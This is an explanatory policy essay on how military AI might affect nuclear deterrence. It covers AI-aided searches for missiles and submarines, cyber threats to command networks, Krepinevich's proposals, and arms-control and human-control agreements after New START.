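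Kallenborn (2019) replied in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* that AI would be used alongside other sources of intelligence. Analysts could check its results against other images, drones could go back for another look, and a spy who saw a submarine leave port would narrow the area to search. An attacker also needs only one window of opportunity, not constant knowledge of where everything is, and "even a peephole is a window". In a crisis, neither government would know whether the other had such an opportunity.

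The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest, and mainly over how much certainty a leader would demand before attacking. Kallenborn thought AI was unlikely to endanger retaliatory forces from day to day. Loss and Johnson accepted that a leader, especially one with too much faith in missile defence, might consider an imperfect capability good enough.

Paul Bracken made the most detailed case that mobile missiles were becoming vulnerable, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). In the Cold War, satellites passed over only occasionally and agents' reports were rare. Bracken expected many sensors to "touch" a target repeatedly, including drone video, phone tracking, hacked computers and insiders' reports. AI would coordinate these sources and pass targets to fast weapons. He didn't expect any single source to be a breakthrough. Because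 the sources are unlikely to share the same blind spots, they provide the independent second look described in the example.

Bracken thought smaller arsenals such as Pakistan's and North Korea's were the most exposed, and that the most likely response was to build more missiles. He cited a 2019 American forecast that China would double its nuclear forces within a decade, and suggested that Beijing might be reacting to AI-directed searches. China's arsenal has since doubled, but Zhang attributes this to China's fear of American counterforce weapons and missile defences, an explanation that doesn't require AI. Bracken also saw a danger in sending mobile launchers out of their bases in a crisis, the usual remedy for vulnerability. No country has ever dispersed its whole mobile force, and a rival that saw it happening might decide to strike first.

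Countries can do a lot to keep their launchers hidden. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani listed netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and hiding places under bridges and in tunnels. In a crisis, a country could also attack the satellites overhead. Moving at night offers less protection than it did, because radar satellites work through cloud and darkness. But most of the other measures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. AI can also help the side that is hiding. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the analyst Edward Geist's view that AI may become a "fog of war machine", better at deception than at exposing what an enemy has hidden.

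### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because most sensors can't detect them. Seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way through it, but the ocean distorts the sound, shipping adds noise, and modern submarines are very quiet. Stefanick (2025) notes that American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, and expects that hunting them would require enormous military spending for a highly uncertain result. An attacker would also have to keep track of any submarine it found, because one travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 180,000 square kilometres a day after contact was lost.

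AI could help find submarines by combining signals too faint to mean much separately. A steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a slight wake that a radar satellite can detect. Software might match these traces with sonar, and underwater drones might then follow the boat. In the most recent assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offers a real but incremental improvement. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are survivable now.

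From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In his net assessment for the Hudson Institute, Krepinevich writes that China and Russia still worry about American anti-submarine forces. An incremental improvement in sonar would probably endanger their submarines before America's, though both countries can keep them close to home and protect them there. China is placing its own sensors on the seabed. Bryan Clark, also of the Hudson Institute, writes that these arrays are spreading around choke points and American operating areas such as the South China Sea, but that new sonar alone will not make the oceans transparent.

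The attacker also needs to find every submarine. Winter-Levy says a single one can carry up to 200 warheads, half of McNamara's benchmark for assured destruction. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea would have only a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten.

### Command networks

Instead of targeting the weapons, an attacker could try to stop the order to fire. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and control, though he is very unsure how well they would work. AI can already find security flaws in software, and *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. Pimpale thinks an attacker could use such flaws to confuse or delay a country's warning systems, though he doubts that anyone could hack those systems outright. Winter-Levy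 expects nuclear command networks to be among a country's best protected, and their defenders will use AI too.

American nuclear command and control uses more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani, and countries build in backups that run on different software and frequencies. Testing an attack on the real networks would risk discovery, which the other side might take as the start of a war. Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation after its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might still delay a response long enough for other weapons to arrive, so it is more dangerous as part of a larger strike than by itself.

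### Would a large lead in AI change this?

Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but he thinks the obstacle is cost. The attacker would have to keep the other side from launching on warning, find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, and intercept whatever survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. A country far ahead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid today's prices.

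Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller saving. He reports that two American rocket companies devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development and another 21 to 22 percent to administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by between half and about two-thirds. For total costs to fall to a tenth, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that some of this cost would fall too, because much of the price of specialised components comes from design and testing. He gives the example of a satellite's star tracker, which can sell for over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

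His argument about missile defence has a similar problem. In his illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. He then supposes a hundredfold reduction in the price of interceptors, to $100,000. But he forecasts only a tenfold reduction, which would make the two prices equal, and the other side could add cheap decoys. Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that Washington was discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. A tenfold price reduction would make that system affordable, but it still wouldn't stop Russia's missiles.

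Cheap satellites are useful against submarines only if their sensors can detect them. Pimpale's plan relies on radar, which can detect wakes "in certain conditions", and on lasers, which need clear weather, so a submarine could hide wherever conditions were bad. Sanchez's doubts about space-based sensors count against this part of the plan, but he was judging the near term and Pimpale is writing about the 2030s.

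Timing is the hardest part of the disagreement to settle. In an earlier and longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimated that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Its rival would see the satellites going up and could build more launchers, sabotage the leader's AI projects or propose a treaty, although Pimpale thinks the leader would have little reason to sign one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive largely because defenders will have time to respond. Lalwani accepts that a very rapid AI takeoff could change this. Even then, the leader would have to build and launch a lot of hardware, while its rival might need only more netting and decoys.

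### Acting on the fear of exposure

A country may change its behaviour long before anyone can find its weapons. Loss and Johnson warned that if states with small arsenals thought AI was making them vulnerable, they might let junior commanders launch missiles or keep warheads with the missile units. A promise not to use AI against their weapons would be hard to believe. Lonergan points out that AI is opaque and that states have reasons to keep their capabilities secret. A government that could find hidden missiles would therefore struggle to prove it without showing its rival what to fix, and one that could not would struggle to prove its inability.

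*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the danger depends on what humans still do, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, puts more weight on how confident a country is that its weapons would survive an attack. A government that is confident it could strike back can wait for better information, so it has little reason to let machines hurry its decisions, while one that expects to lose its weapons within minutes has a strong reason to automate its warning and launch systems. Horowitz offers this as a theory, since militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems.

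Like software that hunts for launchers, an AI warning system would have few real examples to learn from. There is no large record of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train it on simulations. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much during an early "hype period" and perhaps too little later, when it works better than they think. In 1983 a Soviet warning system that used no machine learning reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. An officer who had learned to trust the system might have passed the warning on, so agreements to keep humans in control of nuclear launch do not remove the danger from false warnings.

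## What did Krepinevich recommend, and what has come of it?

Krepinevich wants to keep deterrence. Adapting a line of Churchill's, he writes in the Foreign Affairs essay that it may be the worst form of defence except for all the others. He proposes six measures, all of which the United States could take alone. He proposes no arms-control agreement and mentions New START only to show that Washington and Moscow still wanted parity.

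### Seeing the balance as rivals see it

Krepinevich first recommends a comprehensive net assessment. He says American analysts tend to concentrate on nuclear weapons, while Russian analysts also count missile defences, early-warning systems, cyberweapons and long-range conventional weapons. Chinese strategists usually take a similarly broad view. If the United States and Russia each deploy 1,550 nuclear weapons, an American who counts only those weapons sees parity, but a Russian planner who expects to lose 20 percent of the Russian force to conventional strikes and 10 percent of the rest to missile defences sees about 1,116 Russian weapons against 1,550 American ones.

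In a later net assessment, which the Hudson Institute had published by April 2025, Krepinevich judged that China, and perhaps Russia, considered the balance less favourable to them than he did, because they feared American conventional and cyber strikes. He also found that America's allies had not been seriously worried when its arsenal fell modestly behind those of China and Russia combined. That weakens the political case for parity, although he expected allies to worry more as China's forces grew.

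In December 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held a two-day workshop on a net assessment of the three powers. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance*, a summary of the discussion by Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, does not mention Krepinevich, so it is not evidence of his influence. Participants agreed with him that deterrence was eroding and that an assessment had to cover space, cyberspace and conventional forces. But they thought parity was of limited use as a measure, and they doubted that a classic arms race would follow soon. None of the three governments seemed to believe that having the most warheads would give it a strategic advantage, and the United States probably could not add newly built weapons before the 2040s. The workshop only partly fills the gap Krepinevich described, since it was largely an American discussion of what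 Chinese and Russian leaders think.

### From a ladder to a web

Strategists have long pictured escalation as a ladder, with conventional fighting on the lower rungs and nuclear war at the top. Krepinevich thinks precision weapons and cyberattacks have made the ladder misleading. He suggests picturing a web of crossing paths instead, in which an attack in one domain can provoke a response in another. Because the line between conventional and nuclear war has blurred, planners could use the web to see where a war could turn nuclear with few recognisable stages in between.

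Suppose China and the United States are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan. Chinese forces blind an American missile-warning satellite because it is helping American ships defend themselves. The satellite would also warn of a nuclear attack on the United States, and American leaders cannot tell which function China meant to disable. They put nuclear bombers on alert and strike Chinese missile bases with conventional weapons. Kroenig and Rosenstein point out in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* that some of China's shorter-range missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so the American strike may destroy nuclear weapons by accident. Chinese leaders now see American bombers on alert and their own nuclear force shrinking, which gives them a reason to use some of it before they lose more.

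In this example, blinding a satellite and bombing a missile base bring both countries close to nuclear war, even though an escalation ladder would place both steps well below it. The Livermore participants thought the satellite attack was plausible. The United States had long assumed that attacks on its key satellites would signal nuclear escalation, but its rivals have increasingly concluded that they can disable satellites without catastrophic results. One remedy would be to put nuclear warning and conventional support on separate satellites, so that an enemy could attack one without affecting the other.

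Krepinevich does not draw the web of escalation paths or say which are most likely. A ladder of five kinds of warfare has four upward steps, but if each kind can lead to any other, there are 20 possible steps. A planner needs to know which few of them are dangerous. In his longer report for the Hudson Institute, he adds that planners should study their rivals' escalation paths as well as their own.

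### Warning, attribution, exercises and leaders

Krepinevich wants the United States to "buy back" warning time to relieve the pressure that nearby missiles put on leaders. Under a cost test in the longer report, the extra time should cost no more than a rival would have to spend to cancel it. For example, spending $5 billion on sensors that add five minutes would fail this test if a rival could cancel those minutes with $2 billion of faster missiles.

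Krepinevich also wants faster attribution, to strengthen the threat of punishment. AI may help with this, and in the longer report he also asks for more work by human agents and more interception of communications. But the Livermore participants thought that even credible attribution of cyberattacks rarely led to a timely or politically acceptable response. If a government identified half its attackers and punished half of those, an attacker would face a one-in-four chance of punishment.

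Krepinevich recommends realistic exercises on the scale of a whole campaign against an advanced military, to reduce uncertainty about untested weapons. After September 11, 2001, American forces trained mostly for counterterrorism and counterinsurgency. Exercises would show commanders what works, but they strengthen deterrence only if rivals see the results and are impressed. An exercise that revealed a shortage of missiles might encourage an attack.

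His last recommendation is that policymakers learn how people make decisions under risk, and what each opponent, especially a dictator, most values and fears losing. He says they don't have to become experts, just as leaders in the 1940s didn't have to master quantum physics. The advice is hard to apply. Kroenig and Rosenstein argue that authoritarian leaders value their own survival and their nuclear forces more than their people, and conclude that American weapons should threaten those forces. Their evidence is Putin's tolerance of heavy casualties in Ukraine, an attitude they think Chinese and North Korean leaders probably share. If they are wrong about China, threatening its nuclear forces could make its leaders more afraid of a first strike without deterring them any better.

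### One warhead or ten

By April 2022, in *The New Nuclear Age*, Krepinevich was making proposals about the nuclear forces themselves. He wanted the Biden administration to keep replacing America's ageing missiles, submarines and bombers. Production lines would then still be running in the mid-2030s, so the country could expand its forces if China or Russia expanded theirs. He also thought both rivals would be more willing to negotiate with a country whose weapons were not wearing out.

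Krepinevich favoured land-based missiles with a single warhead because they make poor targets. An attacker must use at least two warheads, and perhaps four, to be confident of destroying one silo. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of success, firing one at each of 100 silos leaves 20 intact on average, firing two at each leaves 4, and firing four at each leaves almost none. The table shows what an attacker gains if it destroys all 100.

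| Warheads on each missile | Warheads destroyed | Used at two per silo | Used at four per silo | Destroyed per warhead used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 0.25–0.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 400 | 0.75–1.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 2.5–5 |

Attacking single-warhead missiles uses up the attacker's arsenal faster than the victim's. Attacking 400 of them would take between 800 and 1,600 warheads, and the higher figure exceeds an entire force of 1,550. The reverse is true of ten-warhead missiles, which are such good targets that their owner has a reason to fire them first, or as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Krepinevich noted that China had deployed missiles able to carry ten warheads and that Russia was developing one that could carry up to 15. Loading such missiles with only one warhead would not solve the problem, because their owner could add the others at short notice.

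The exchange ratio will not stop every attacker, because a government trying to save its own cities might willingly use 200 warheads to destroy 100. But it would then be weaker against the third nuclear power, and the Livermore participants thought this "bystander" effect should discourage first strikes. They also warned that leaders who felt safe from a first strike might be more willing to risk smaller acts of aggression.

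Some American analysts instead want to add warheads to existing missiles. Kroenig and Rosenstein urged the United States to do this with its Minuteman III missiles as soon as New START expired, and one speaker at Livermore proposed doing it with both land- and sea-based missiles. This is the quickest way to cover more Chinese targets, but it also makes missiles in silos more valuable targets. If each missile carried three warheads, an attacker that used two warheads on a silo would destroy three.

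Krepinevich also wanted to spread warheads over more submarines and keep a larger share of them on patrol. The second change matters more. If a third of the warheads are in port, an attack on the ports destroys a third of them whether they are on 12 boats or 24. In his later net assessment, he notes that American plans base all the missile submarines at two ports.

### Would higher limits keep other countries out?

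Krepinevich's most unusual proposal in 2022 was that the United States, Russia and China might be safer if each kept about 6,000 deployed nuclear weapons, the ceiling in the original START treaty. If China instead joined a treaty with a limit of 1,550, he argued, India or Pakistan might think it could become a great nuclear power too. Even 500 weapons in a smaller country's hands would complicate American planning, and China might help friendly states build them to get around its own limit. Under the higher limit, a country with 200 warheads would have to build 5,800 more to catch up, compared with 1,350 under the lower one.

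In the net assessment, Krepinevich names Japan and South Korea, along with India, as the most likely entrants in a "World of Low Numbers". He also describes a world in which China and the United States each deploy 10,000 weapons while Russia stays near 1,550. In theory, this would solve the problem of parity among three powers, because the two dominant ones could match each other again.

The argument assumes that other countries decide how much to build based on the great powers' limit. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and neither India nor Pakistan has come close to its limit of 1,550 warheads since. Krepinevich himself writes that a much larger Chinese arsenal might lead India to expand its own, and that Pakistan might follow, which suggests that they respond to their rivals' arsenals instead. Letting China build up to 6,000 could therefore cause the growth he wants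 to prevent.

Higher limits would also undo much of the benefit of single-warhead missiles. An attacker with 1,550 warheads could not use 1,600 against 400 silos, but an attacker with 6,000 could do so with only 27 percent of its force. The United States would also have trouble building that many warheads, since Krepinevich himself describes its nuclear industry as eroded.

### Bans that Krepinevich wants studied

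In the net assessment, Krepinevich also considers arms-control agreements that might make the United States safer, though he asks only for research into them. The first would ban missiles with multiple warheads, for the reason shown in the table. It might also ban dual-use missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and so caused the accident in the Taiwan example. Another would ban nuclear ballistic missiles of less than intercontinental range, which give neighbouring countries little warning. He also wants to study missile defences that protect only some targets without revealing which, so that an attacker must aim extra warheads at all of them.

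Krepinevich thinks some of these terms could favour Washington, which is also why Beijing and Moscow might refuse them. Many of their land-based missiles carry several warheads, while American ones carry one. A ban on multiple-warhead missiles that included those on submarines would be more balanced, but it would cut deeply into the strongest part of the American force. He does not say in his summary whether the ban would cover submarines. He admits that the United States may be in a weak bargaining position, and would strengthen it by restoring the nuclear industry and keeping missile production lines open.

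### After New START

No treaty has replaced New START. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend the treaty's limits mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's buildup. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the central limits while Russia and the United States worked out a new agreement, but Donald Trump declined. His Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called for arms control that included China. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball reports that no negotiations are under way with Russia or China.

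Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Xinhua published, they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

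China's position may have shifted slightly. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump said that same day that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, so they may not have dropped the demand. American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to meet again because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

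Kimball wants the three powers, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. A freeze would rule out both Krepinevich's 6,000-weapon idea and the extra Minuteman warheads. But China would have to accept a much smaller force than its rivals, and it might refuse if it still doubts its weapons would survive a first strike.

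### Human control of nuclear weapons

Krepinevich did not propose limits on AI in nuclear command in the 2019 essay, but governments have since begun to discuss them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes the agreement but thinks it leaves out the harder problem, which is that AI used in intelligence or conventional forces could shape what a president believes about an attack, perhaps without the president knowing.

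The closest thing to a successor is an understanding Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen, which covers military AI in general. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but then spoke only of major operations. The narrower version would leave out many of the smaller decisions that worry Shanahan. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The two leaders also left AI out of their declaration with Putin.

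Two months earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In the Taiwan example, Chinese leaders could use such a channel to explain why they had blinded the satellite, but American leaders would still have to decide whether to believe them.
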